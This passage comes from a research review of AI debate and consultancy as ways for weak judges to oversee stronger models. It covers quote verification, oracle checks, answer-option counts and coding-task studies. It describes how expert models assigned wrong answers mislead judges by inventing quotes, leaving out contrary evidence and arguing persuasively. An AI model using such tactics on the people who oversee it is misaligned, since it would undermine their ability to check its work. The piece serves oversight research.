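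Disagreement resolution also did best relative to debate when the judge was weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, it led debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each test, but debate led by about 3 points with the stronger judges. This fits the idea that debate is useful only when the judge has a certain level of ability.

Debate did better in an experiment that hid an image from the judge. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) also used questions on which two experts disagreed, and had each expert defend its own answer. The experts were four small models that could see the image, and the judge was a larger model that could read only text. On disagreements involving Molmo-O, the weakest expert, accuracy was 30.7 percent for Molmo-O alone, 46.5 percent for the judge after consultancy and 59.3 percent after debate. On disagreements involving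 Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest expert, accuracy was 55.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL alone, 59.9 percent for the judge after consultancy and 60.5 percent after debate.

Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from almost 13 points to less than 1 when one of the experts was strong. Even the larger lead is hard to attribute to debating, because the debate judge received descriptions of the image from both experts, while the consultancy judge received only one. Two descriptions could help a judge that can't see the image even if the experts never replied to each other. Adhikari and Lapata did not include double consultancy, which would have given the judge both descriptions and both arguments without the experts replying to each other.

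## What do verified quotes contribute?

In the QuALITY studies from 2023 onwards, the judge couldn't see the story, but experts could show the judge passages from it alongside their arguments, and software confirmed that the passages were genuine. Some of debate's success on hidden-text tasks may therefore come from the quotes rather than from the contest between the debaters.

### How a quote gets its label

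Khan and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail. A debater writes an argument and puts tags around any passage it presents as a quote. A program then removes punctuation from the quote and the story, converts both to lowercase, and searches the story for the exact words. It labels the quote verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't. It ignores untagged text, even inside ordinary quotation marks. The judge reads the labelled argument with instructions to trust only verified quotes.

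The debaters also see the labels in the next round and are instructed to point out when an opponent offers no quotes. A debater who invents a quote therefore risks losing the judge's trust and giving the opponent something to attack.

If the debater for B in the mining-ship story quotes Varga as saying "They paid me for our position", the program marks the quote as unverified because the line isn't in the story. A quote from the scene where Varga takes money from a stranger would pass, even if the debater misinterpreted it, because the program checks only whether the words appear in the story.

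Exact matching also fails to separate innocent copying errors from fabricated quotes, which got the same label in the system described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Kenton and colleagues used similar labels on their hidden-text tasks and adapted their judge instructions from Khan and colleagues.

### How little of the story the judge sees

Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn and each consultant up to 500. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story. Without a limit, experts could quote so much that the judge would no longer lack the information they have, and the task would no longer test oversight. Anthropic's experiment set no limit, but the researchers monitored quoting during training and would have penalised a sharp rise. The amount stayed roughly constant.

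The table shows how much text the experts in the 2023 study quoted. For the GPT-4 sessions, the share of the story revealed is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the average number of rounds by the number of new characters of text quoted per round. The same calculation reproduces the published shares for the human sessions.

| Sessions | Average rounds | New characters quoted per round (limit 500) | Share of quoted material that was repetition | Share of story revealed |
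|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 362 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 402 | 2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 127 | 35% | about 1.7% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 169 | 26% | about 2.6% |

Human consultants revealed the most text, yet their judges were the least accurate of the four groups. More genuine evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict if the person choosing it wants to mislead.

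Consultants quoted more than debaters in total, mostly because consultancies lasted longer. Per round, they quoted only about 11 percent more. Part of the reason may be, as Michael and colleagues suggest, that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility if the opponent can't refute it.

With GPT-4, by contrast, judges said in feedback sessions that they struggled to get new quotes. Its debates therefore had little evidence as well as weak arguments, which makes them a poor guide to how debate performs when the debaters quote well.

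In the 2024 study, Khan and colleagues also found that stronger debaters from the same model family used more verified quotes, while weaker debaters were more likely to fabricate or repeat quotes. The program labelled the quotes in each draft before another model picked the most persuasive draft, so the selection could favour drafts with verified quotes. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but debaters could become more persuasive by quoting the story accurately. Persuasiveness might not improve judges' accuracy as much where debaters have no verified quotes to use.

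### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

Khan and colleagues tested quotes and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The experts could only quote the story in one condition, only argue in another, and do both in a third, as in the main experiment. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone.

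Judges do badly with arguments alone because a liar can invent a consistent account. A consultant defending B could describe a secret call between Varga and the rival firm, name the buyer and state the price. In a debate, the opponent would deny that the call happened, but a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell who is lying.

An expert restricted to quotes can only use what the author wrote. The debater for A can show the log entry saying that nobody else must come, while the debater for B, the wrong answer, has to find real passages that happen to fit it. Once both can also argue in their own words, the debater for B can dismiss the log entry as a cover story. Khan and colleagues concluded that letting experts use their own words helped the side defending the wrong answer.

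They kept the arguments anyway, because people find debates with arguments more natural to read and real uses of language models would include arguments. The model judge could therefore have been more accurate with these experts than the 76 percent they reported for debate.

The arguing itself seems to have lowered accuracy, which counts against debate. But the experts were still competing when they could only quote, because each debater had a reason to find the passages that hurt the other side. The test also used only a model judge, and people might benefit more from the arguments, though there is some reason to doubt it. In the first 2022 experiment, people given snippets from both sides did no better when they also had arguments. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges partway through the study, 81 percent of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotes.

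### Do quotes widen debate's lead?

The 2024 test supports the claim that quotes raise accuracy, at least for model judges. Accuracy was higher with quotes in both debate and consultancy, but this doesn't establish that quotes help more in debate. That depends on how much accuracy rises in each protocol.

Verified quotes can help both debate and consultancy while either widening or narrowing debate's lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that debate scores 60 percent without quotes and 75 percent with them, while consultancy scores 50 percent without them. If quotes raise consultancy to 55 percent, debate's lead grows from 10 points to 20. If they raise it to 70 percent, the lead shrinks to 5.

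Verified quotes may help debate more than consultancy because they let an honest debater prove a point that would otherwise be one expert's word against another's. But they may help consultancy more because a lone consultant has no opponent to challenge a fabrication, so the program that verifies quotes is the only check.

Debate can outperform consultancy on at least some tasks even when judges have no verified quotes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, the experts cited sources that judges could not consult, and debate still led by ten points on COVID-19 claims. But those judges already knew something about the pandemic, so they depended on the experts less than a judge who hasn't read the story does. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

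Their test also can't separate the value of quoting from the value of checking quotes, because the arguments-only condition removed both. Separating them would require another condition in which experts quote freely and nobody checks the quotes.

### Judges who ignore the label

Labelling quotes as verified helps only if the judge acts on the labels. Khan and colleagues found that, with their early instructions, model judges believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. They took finished debates on 150 questions and relabelled verified quotes as unverified, changing the correct debater's quotes in some copies and the incorrect debater's in others. Accuracy barely changed, so the labels had almost no effect.

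The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and, in the part of the prompt that guides the judge's reasoning, added advice on using them. After that, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotes lost their verified labels and low when the correct debater's did. Judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotes despite the warning.

A study's result can therefore depend on a few lines in the judge's instructions. Two teams could use the same debaters, stories and checking program but measure different accuracy if only one team's judge had learned to distrust unverified quotes.

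The altered debates also show that a judge may discount genuine quotes if they are wrongly labelled, as happened when the researchers relabelled the correct debater's quotes. An honest debater who miscopies a line could lose in the same way, but this seems to have been rare. When Khan and colleagues examined their human judges' mistakes, they found that unverified quotes from the honest side contributed to 3 percent of the wrong verdicts in consultancy and none in debate.

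### True quotes that mislead

Verifying quotes can stop an expert from inventing evidence but not from leaving it out. Consultants left evidence out in most of the consultancies that judges got wrong in the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. Untruthful consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Judges often asked for evidence on the other side, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it did not exist.

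Every quote in such a session may be verified. The consultant defending B can quote the scene with the money word for word, and the verified label may even make the case more convincing. The program cannot report that a log entry elsewhere in the story supports a different answer. An opponent can point this out by quoting the entry, which is a good reason to combine quote checking with debate.

Some correct answers also can't be proved by quoting a single line. In the same analysis, the answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26 percent of the misjudged debates and required large inferences beyond the text in 14 percent. A debate could fall into both groups. The corresponding figures for consultancy were 5 and 4 percent. This suggests that missing evidence was the main obstacle in consultancy, while the remaining mistakes in debate came more often from questions that quotes could not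 easily settle. It doesn't show that such questions were harder in debate, because the figures are shares of the mistakes in each format.

How often a quote can settle a question depends partly on which questions the researchers keep. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that readers said they could answer from only a sentence or two of the story, because a single quote might have decided the debate. In a study that kept those questions, quotes would probably be more valuable and argument less necessary.

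### When the judge chooses what to check

The quote program checks every passage the experts tag. A judge might instead have only the most important claims checked, but in a 2026 experiment, a few such checks made judges perform worse.

The experimenter had a model write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, along with 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and neither judge could see the description. After reading the debate, the judge could ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B model with access to the description, whether the description supported an assertion. The oracle could answer yes, no or "not addressed".

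There were three debates on each question, for a total of 318 transcripts. Each judge decided every transcript four times, with a limit of zero, one, two and then five queries. The larger judge also decided 39 of them with a limit of twenty. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
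| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

With two queries, the number of debates the larger judge got wrong rose from about 6 to about 30, which is too large an increase to dismiss as chance. The smaller judge's increase with two queries is probably real too, but its increases with one and five queries are small enough to be noise.

The experimenter read the debates that judges had decided correctly without the oracle and incorrectly with it, and found two main causes. The first was that the oracle rejected true or nearly true claims by the honest debater when the judge asked about them. For example, a judge asked whether the text said that one government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable.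 Errors of this kind accounted for about 60 percent of the larger judge's new mistakes.

In the second, the judge asked about a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge wrongly took this as support for the debater's whole case. About 80 percent of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind.

Both mistakes come from giving too much weight to one or two answers. A judge who used the oracle well would do at least as well on average as one without it, because the judge could ignore the answers. But a judge can easily mistake a single yes or no about one claim for a verdict on the debater who made it. Further queries can put that claim in context, which may be why the larger judge did better with five than with two. The perfect score with twenty is weaker evidence than it looks, because even at the error rate without queries, we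 would expect fewer than one mistake in 39 debates.

The oracle was also less reliable than the quote program because it had to interpret claims rather than match words, so a better oracle might prevent many mistakes of the first kind. The dishonest debaters were also easy to beat. The larger judge was right 98 percent of the time with no way to check anything, so checking could raise its accuracy by only about two points but could lower it by much more. The experiment had no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show whether limited checking would change debate's lead over consultancy.

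### Judges who can check for themselves

When nothing is hidden, the judge can check the experts' reasoning directly, by tracing a program or redoing a calculation. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see how often judges did this. They compared consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's case, with debate, which adds the critic. In the three expert-judge pairings where debate helped, judges checked the reasoning in 88 to 100 percent of correct verdicts after consultancy and 91 to 100 percent after debate.

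In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked the reasoning less often when a critic was present. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B checked it in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31 percent after debate. For the other judge, Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67 to 53 percent. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of the same experiments, reports that these judges summarised the arguments instead of verifying them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did try to verify.

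These judges seem to have relied on the critic to do the checking, yet their overall scores did not change. Checks full of arithmetic mistakes may not have helped them much, or the critic's help may have made up for the lost checks. Either way, giving a judge access to all the evidence doesn't ensure that the judge will examine it.

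## What does the number of answer options change?

QuALITY questions have four answer options, but the main debate studies kept only two. The number of options affects how well a judge can do by guessing and how often a randomly assigned consultant is right. The choice of wrong option also matters, because some are much easier to reject than others.

No debate study seems to have compared two answer options with four on the same questions while keeping everything else fixed. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* guessed that four options would lower accuracy but make debate do better relative to some baselines, because the judge would learn more about the story from reading four arguments. Its experiments used only two options, so this guess remains untested. The four-option figures in this section are calculated rather than measured.

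### Which wrong option stays in

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both cut QuALITY's questions to two options, keeping the correct answer and the wrong one that QuALITY's readers had named as the best distractor. For their human judges, Khan et al. also checked every pair of answers by hand and dropped questions that no longer made sense with two options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

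In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues usually paired the correct answer with a wrong option picked at random. They made several exceptions, including QuALITY, for which they reused 400 of Khan and colleagues' questions.

| Task in the 2024 study | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| QuALITY | The best distractor |
| Multiple-choice exam, science and image questions | One of the wrong options, picked at random |
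| School mathematics | A program written by Gemini Pro 1.0 that gave the wrong result |
| Logic puzzles | The correct reasoning with statements reversed, so that "is" became "is not" |
| Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The other of the two possible answers |

Suppose the mining-ship question had two more options: C, that Varga wants to save power for the heaters, and D, that Varga mistakes the radio for a bomb. The story mentions a power shortage once and never mentions a bomb. Suppose also that after a debate, judges choose A over B 75 percent of the time, over C 90 percent of the time, and over D 96 percent of the time. A study that kept only B, the best distractor, would report 75 percent accuracy, while one that picked the wrong option at random would average 87 percent with the same debaters and judges.

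An easy distractor also helps a judge who works alone, at least when the judge can see all the evidence, so debate has less room to improve on direct answering. Random distractors may therefore be one reason why Kenton and colleagues found little benefit from debate on visible-information tasks. Debaters also had a clearer advantage when arguing for the truth on those tasks than on hidden-text ones, as we would expect with easy distractors. But the two groups of tasks also differ in subject and in what the judge can see, so the distractors may not be responsible.

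### Models that give up on the wrong answer

A weak distractor can also make a model more likely to concede. On exam-style questions, the models in Khan and colleagues' study often conceded or pointed out the errors they had just introduced, and changing the prompts didn't stop this.

Even on QuALITY, where concessions were rarer, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions in an extra 3 percent of questions. When the researchers gave the debater for the wrong answer its own advice on how to deceive, judge accuracy rose, but mostly because that debater now admitted that its answer was wrong. Because a prompt that makes models concede raises judge accuracy but lowers their win rate, the researchers chose prompts by how often debaters won when arguing both sides rather than by judge accuracy.

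Concessions can also shrink debate's lead over consultancy. By the earlier estimates, Khan and colleagues' model judge was right about 94 percent of the time with truthful consultants, 14 percent with untruthful ones and 76 percent in debate. Suppose the expert defending the wrong answer concedes on a random tenth of questions, and the judge always gets those right. Debate accuracy rises to about 78 percent. Accuracy with untruthful consultants rises to about 23 percent, which raises consultancy's average from about 54 to 58 percent. Consultancy gains about 4 points and debate about 2 because the judge was wrong much more often with untruthful consultants than in debate, so concessions correct more of its errors there.

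### Correcting for lucky guesses

Guessing pays better with two options than with four. To compare scores across formats, suppose the judge works out the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Accuracy is then

a = s + (1 − s)/k,

and solving for s gives the chance-corrected score:

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A score of 0 means the judge did no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every verdict was right. The table applies the formula to Khan and colleagues' results, which all come from questions with two answer options.

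| Judge and protocol | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, debate | 76% | 52% |
| Model judge, consultancy | 54% | 8% |
| Model judge, direct answering | 48% | −4% |
| Human judges, debate | 88% | 76% |
| Human judges, consultancy | 78% | 56% |
| Human judges, direct answering | 60% | 20% |

With four options, 76 percent accuracy would give a corrected score of 68 percent, compared with 52 percent for two options. A judge with a corrected score of 52 percent would answer only 64 percent of four-option questions correctly. A fall in accuracy from 76 to 64 percent when moving from two options to four would therefore not show that debate had become less informative.

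The correction assumes that the judge either knows the answer or has no idea. A judge who can rule out two of the four options but can't choose between the other two will score 50 percent on average, or 33 percent after correction, without knowing the answer.

The chance correction also assumes that a judge without help scores 1/k. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the judge was right 67 percent of the time with no arguments, which is 34 percent after correction. The debate judge's best score, 77.7 percent, becomes 55 percent. The judge could therefore reach well over half of that corrected score without a debate. When a study has measured direct answering, that measurement is a better baseline than 1/k. The chance-corrected score is the performance gap recovered (PGR) with the floor set at 1/k and the ceiling at 100 percent.

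The right value of k is the number of answers the judge is choosing between, which may be smaller than the number of options in the original question. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the experts chose from the full set of options, but the judge was in effect choosing between the two answers they proposed, one of which was always right. Debate's average of 49.2 percent is therefore about −2 percent after correction. Using k = 4 because the original question had four options would give 32 percent, which would suggest that debate had helped considerably.

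### A consultant with four answers to choose from

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that scoring consultancy by judge accuracy requires assuming how often the consultant argues for each answer. With two options, researchers usually assume that the consultant argues for each one half the time. If they assign one of k options at random, the consultant argues for the correct answer with probability 1/k. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four.

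More generally, suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer at a fixed rate r, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise picks at random from the remaining k − 1 options. Accuracy is

(1/k)·r + (1 − 1/k)·(1 − r)/(k − 1) = r/k + (1 − r)/k = 1/k.

As in the two-option case, the level of trust makes no difference to the score.

Khan and colleagues' model judge was right in 94 percent of sessions with a truthful consultant and 14 percent with an untruthful one. With two options, rejecting the wrong answer meant choosing the right one, but with four, the judge would still have to find the right answer among the other three. If it picked at random, it would be right in about 5 percent (14/3) of sessions with an untruthful consultant. If the consultant were truthful in a quarter of sessions, overall accuracy would be ¼ × 94 + ¾ × 14/3, or about 27 percent. The corrected score would fall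 from 8 percent to about 3, even though the judge would be just as good at recognising a false claim.

Experimenters could break the link by making the consultant right half the time even with four options. But then a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50 percent, twice the rate of guessing. Debate judges would have no such shortcut, because each of the four answers would start with a 25 percent chance of being right. With four options, the reasoning that led Michael and colleagues to choose one half would therefore require the consultant to be right one quarter of the time.

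The number of options also affects open consultancy, even though the consultant chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose correctly on 71 percent of image questions with two options. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew 42 percent and would choose correctly on about 57 percent with four options. By the formula for honesty rates, average accuracy would then fall even if judges responded to right and wrong choices exactly as before.

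### Debating four answers two at a time

Four options make six possible pairs, AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, and the correct answer is in three of them. Suppose experimenters hold a debate on every pair and accept an answer only if it wins all three of its debates. If the correct answer wins each debate 76 percent of the time, and the results are independent, it wins all three with probability

0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.44.

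Independence is a strong assumption because all three debates concern the same story, so the presence or absence of one decisive passage could settle all of them. Without that assumption, the correct answer could win all three anywhere from 28 to 76 percent of the time. It would win all three 76 percent of the time if the results always matched, and 28 percent if it never lost more than one debate on the same question, since each debate would then rule out a different 24 percent of questions.

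The independent estimate of 44 percent is probably also too low, because Khan and colleagues measured the 76 percent against the best distractor. If the correct answer beat the other two distractors 88 and 95 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 64 percent.

The 44 percent also isn't comparable with the usual 25 percent for guessing, because if a coin toss decided every debate, the correct answer would win all three only one time in eight. Half the time, no answer would win all three. The result also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. In a knockout, the correct answer needs only two wins, so under the same assumptions it would win 0.76², or 58 percent, of the time.

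The judge could instead read all four cases at once and make a single choice. A judge with 76 percent accuracy on two options is about 3.17 times as likely to choose the correct answer as the distractor. If that ratio held for each distractor regardless of the other options, the judge would choose the correct answer in 3.17/(3.17 + 3), or about 51 percent, of four-way debates.

But adding options can change how a model compares the original two. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested this on Jev, a model that chooses among listed options, and found that its choices depended on which other options were present. But adding as many as 128 unrelated questions to the same request changed its average probability for an option by less than 0.0006. Jev was not judging debates, so the result gives little indication of how far the 51 percent might be off, but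 it is a reason not to rely on two-option results to predict four-option ones.

A four-way debate would also divide the judge's attention. Khan and colleagues allowed each of two debaters 150 words per round. Splitting the same total among four debaters would leave each with 75. Giving all four 150 words would double the length of the transcript, so any change in accuracy could come from the added length rather than the number of options.

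### Knowing that one of two answers is right

In two-option studies, the judge knows before the experts say anything that exactly one of the two answers is correct, so any evidence against B is equally evidence for A. If the debater for B can't explain why Varga would smash a radio that the rival firm needed, the judge can choose A without seeing the log entry about the infection. With four equally likely options, ruling out B raises the chance of A only from 25 to 33 percent, and the judge still needs a reason to prefer A to C and D.

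Having only two options also helps consultancy judges, because a judge who catches the consultant defending a wrong answer then knows the right one. In the 2023 study, judges were right in 87 percent of the sessions in which GPT-4 defended a wrong answer. With four options, a judge who caught the consultant just as often but had to guess among the other three answers would be right only 29 percent of the time in those sessions. Extra options might therefore favor debate over consultancy, because someone in the debate would still be arguing for the correct answer. That fits Anthropic's guess, but it depends on whether the judge can follow four cases.

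In the Jev experiment, the model was right 85.4 percent of the time when it chose among the options. On the same sets of options, it was right at most 78.5 percent of the time when it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each one and the researchers took the option with the highest probability of "yes". This suggests that judging each answer on its own is harder than picking the best from a list, though the experiment used only one model and had no experts arguing.

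The two-option design remains in use. In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues gave judges one true and one false statement for each topic. Outside such experiments, a supervisor usually has no guarantee that either answer is correct. Judges also lack this guarantee in the proposer and critic format used by Elasky and colleagues.

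## What happens when the models write their own answers?

When two models each write a program for the same task, both, one or neither may work. The judge can no longer infer that one program is right because the other is wrong, and has to accept or reject each separately. As in open consultancy, the experimenters don't need to tell any model to defend a wrong answer.

Several research groups studied free-form answers in 2026. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) focused on the format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, a paper for the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. Elasky and Nakasako found in February that debate usually made judges less accurate, but in a second study in May, with Naman Goyal, they found that it helped some judges considerably.

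### The February study

The February study used coding tasks from BigCodeBench+, where automated tests decide whether a Python program works, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-5-nano judged arguments from the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The judges saw the whole problem and could accept both solutions or reject both.

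Elasky and Nakasako compared seven formats.

| Format | What the judge sees besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nothing |
| One proposer, answer only | One solution |
| One proposer, consultancy | One solution and its author's case for it |
| One proposer, debate | One solution and an exchange between its author and a critic |
| Two proposers, answers only | Two solutions |
| Two proposers, double consultancy | Two solutions and a separate case for each |
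| Two proposers, debate | Two solutions and an exchange between their authors |

The models wrote their solutions first and then gave two rounds of speeches. Both models spoke at the same time in each round, so a speech could only respond to the previous round. In half the comparisons, the model wrote four drafts of each speech and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, leaving the solution unchanged. Combining two tasks, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and one or four drafts gave 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy.

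Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 comparisons, tied in four and more accurate in one. With two proposers, it was significantly less accurate in six of eight comparisons and never better.

The largest gap appeared on coding tasks where both GPT-5-mini proposers were wrong. Judges got 62 percent of these cases right after double consultancy and 11 percent after debate. Across all coding rounds with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge accepted 30 percent of wrong solutions (the false positive rate) with the answers alone, 39 percent after double consultancy and 90 percent after debate.

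Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. But if the judge accepted exactly one of two wrong solutions, the false positive rate in those rounds would be 50 percent. A rate of 90 percent suggests that the judge usually accepted both. That fits better with their other observation, from preliminary data, that judges tend to declare both solutions correct.

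Average accuracy partly hides this failure. Both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82 percent of coding rounds, and a judge who accepted every answer would have made no mistakes in those rounds. A supervisor most needs the judge to object when both proposers are wrong, but that happened in at most 18 percent of rounds, so even a 51-point difference there could change overall accuracy by only about 9 points.

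Accepting every answer would work much less well on the puzzles than on coding. With Qwen3-8B, both proposers were right in 67 percent of coding rounds and 6 percent of puzzle rounds. With GPT-5-mini, both were right in 44 percent of puzzle rounds.

### Showing the judge only the answers

In the answers-only formats, Elasky and Nakasako removed every speech and showed judges only the proposed solutions. Judges did as well as or better than they did with speeches in nearly every condition. On the coding tasks, they were significantly more accurate than after either kind of debate (p < 0.001). On ARC-AGI, their accuracy matched that of whichever did better, debate or consultancy.

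Any improvement over direct answering therefore came from seeing a stronger model's solution. A judge with a finished program only has to check it, which is usually easier than writing one. The 2022 reading experiments suggested the same conclusion.

The researchers also counted how often the speeches changed a verdict the judge had reached from the answers alone. Double consultancy changed 4.6 percent of verdicts, while debate between two proposers changed 21 percent. Of the changes in debate, 76 percent made the verdict worse, so debate worsened about 16 percent of all verdicts and improved at most 5 percent.

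Choosing the best of four drafts of each speech raised debate's accuracy on ARC-AGI by 2.8 to 7.5 points with GPT-5-mini and 0.4 to 6.8 points with Qwen3-8B, while consultancy barely changed or got worse. This selection produced debate's only win. With one GPT-5-mini proposer and one draft per speech, debate scored 72.6 percent on the puzzles and consultancy scored 78.0 percent. With four drafts, debate scored 80.1 percent and consultancy 75.0 percent. Elasky and Nakasako took this as a hint that training debaters might help, but on coding tasks with one proposer, the extra drafts helped consultancy slightly more.

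On the hardest questions, single-proposer debate also scored 18.4 points higher than consultancy on answer accuracy, which is measured separately from verdict accuracy. Consultancy kept its lead in verdict accuracy at every level of difficulty.

### When the answer key is wrong

A false positive is a mistake only if the answer key is right. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the original BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing these faults raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points, several times more than most differences between formats. They credit the debates with exposing many of the faults, because models that examined each other's programs often disagreed about what the instructions meant.

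A later and fuller review by Elasky and colleagues flagged problems in 646 of the original tasks, so the version they used in February probably still contained many flawed tasks. In one task, the instructions asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but a program had to return nine to pass the tests. Both debaters' programs returned ten, so they failed, even though the judge had accepted them. The study would have counted this as a judge fooled by two wrong answers.

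Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90 percent false positive rate to faulty tests rather than to debate itself. This is plausible but incomplete. Faulty tests also lower judges' scores in consultancy, so they can explain debate's deficit only if debate made judges more willing to accept code that the tests wrongly failed. The researchers have not published a rerun of the two-proposer format on the repaired tasks. Faulty coding tests also can't explain debate's losses on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Only eight of the 16 comparisons used coding tasks, so at least three of debate's 11 losses came from the puzzles.

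### One proposer and one critic, May 2026

By May, the researchers had dropped the format with two proposers. They had realised that if the judge scores each model only on its own answer, neither has a reason to engage with the other. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the new experiments, which used one proposer and one critic. The critic was a second copy of the same model and could agree or disagree with the proposer.

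The main baseline was open consultancy. Two shorter formats left out the later speeches. One showed the judge only the solution, and the other also showed the critic's opening statement.

For coding, the researchers switched to CodeContests+, a collection of competitive programming problems. For logic, they used ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of grid puzzles. Working alone, the stronger models solved 61 to 74 percent of the problems. The coding judges solved 52 to 65 percent, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 29 percent of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash only 13 percent.

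The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Because of rounding, some leads differ slightly from the gaps between the scores shown.

| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
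| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | −0.2 |

Debate had a large and statistically significant lead in the first three pairings and no detectable effect in the last two. In the first three, it also beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points, so this time the speeches helped.

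Most of the gain over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell from 16.0 to 8.7 percent with the larger Qwen judge, from 18.3 to 8.3 percent with Gemini 3 Flash and from 27.7 to 18.5 percent with Opus 4.5. Judges rejected correct solutions about as rarely as in consultancy. In training, accepting a wrong solution is probably the worse error because it rewards the model for bad work.

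When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, however, it often rejected correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. The critic's opening helped mainly by persuading it to accept those answers.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. A second advocate was not an effective substitute for the critic. When the researchers gave coding judges two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly over ordinary consultancy, and Qwen3-4B did 5.6 points worse.

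### A better critic and a judge who checks

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this is not enough to make a critic useful. The stronger model had this advantage in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* proposes two stricter conditions.

First, the critic must classify solutions more accurately than the judge does from the answer alone. The critics did so in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was slightly less accurate than the judge gpt-oss-20B and less than one point more accurate than the judge Qwen3-4B, so its opinion could barely improve those judges' accuracy.

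The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims, not merely summarise them. In one coding problem, for example, the program receives a number of points, n, and a target, s. It must join the points into a tree whose branch sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program ruled out only targets smaller than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1, which is five for three points.

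Without a critic, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge could check one small calculation instead of assessing the whole program. It worked out the minimum for itself, tried three points with a target of three, found that the program would attempt an impossible tree, and changed its verdict to a rejection.

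In one failed case, the proposer's program worked for every input except zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified the problem with zero, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did not test that objection against the code. It wrote a table of checks that wrongly claimed the program had a special rule for zero, then accepted the program with high confidence.

Both conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from five pairings, and the researchers identified the conditions after seeing the results. Both held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or whether careful checking would help when the critic is no better than the judge.

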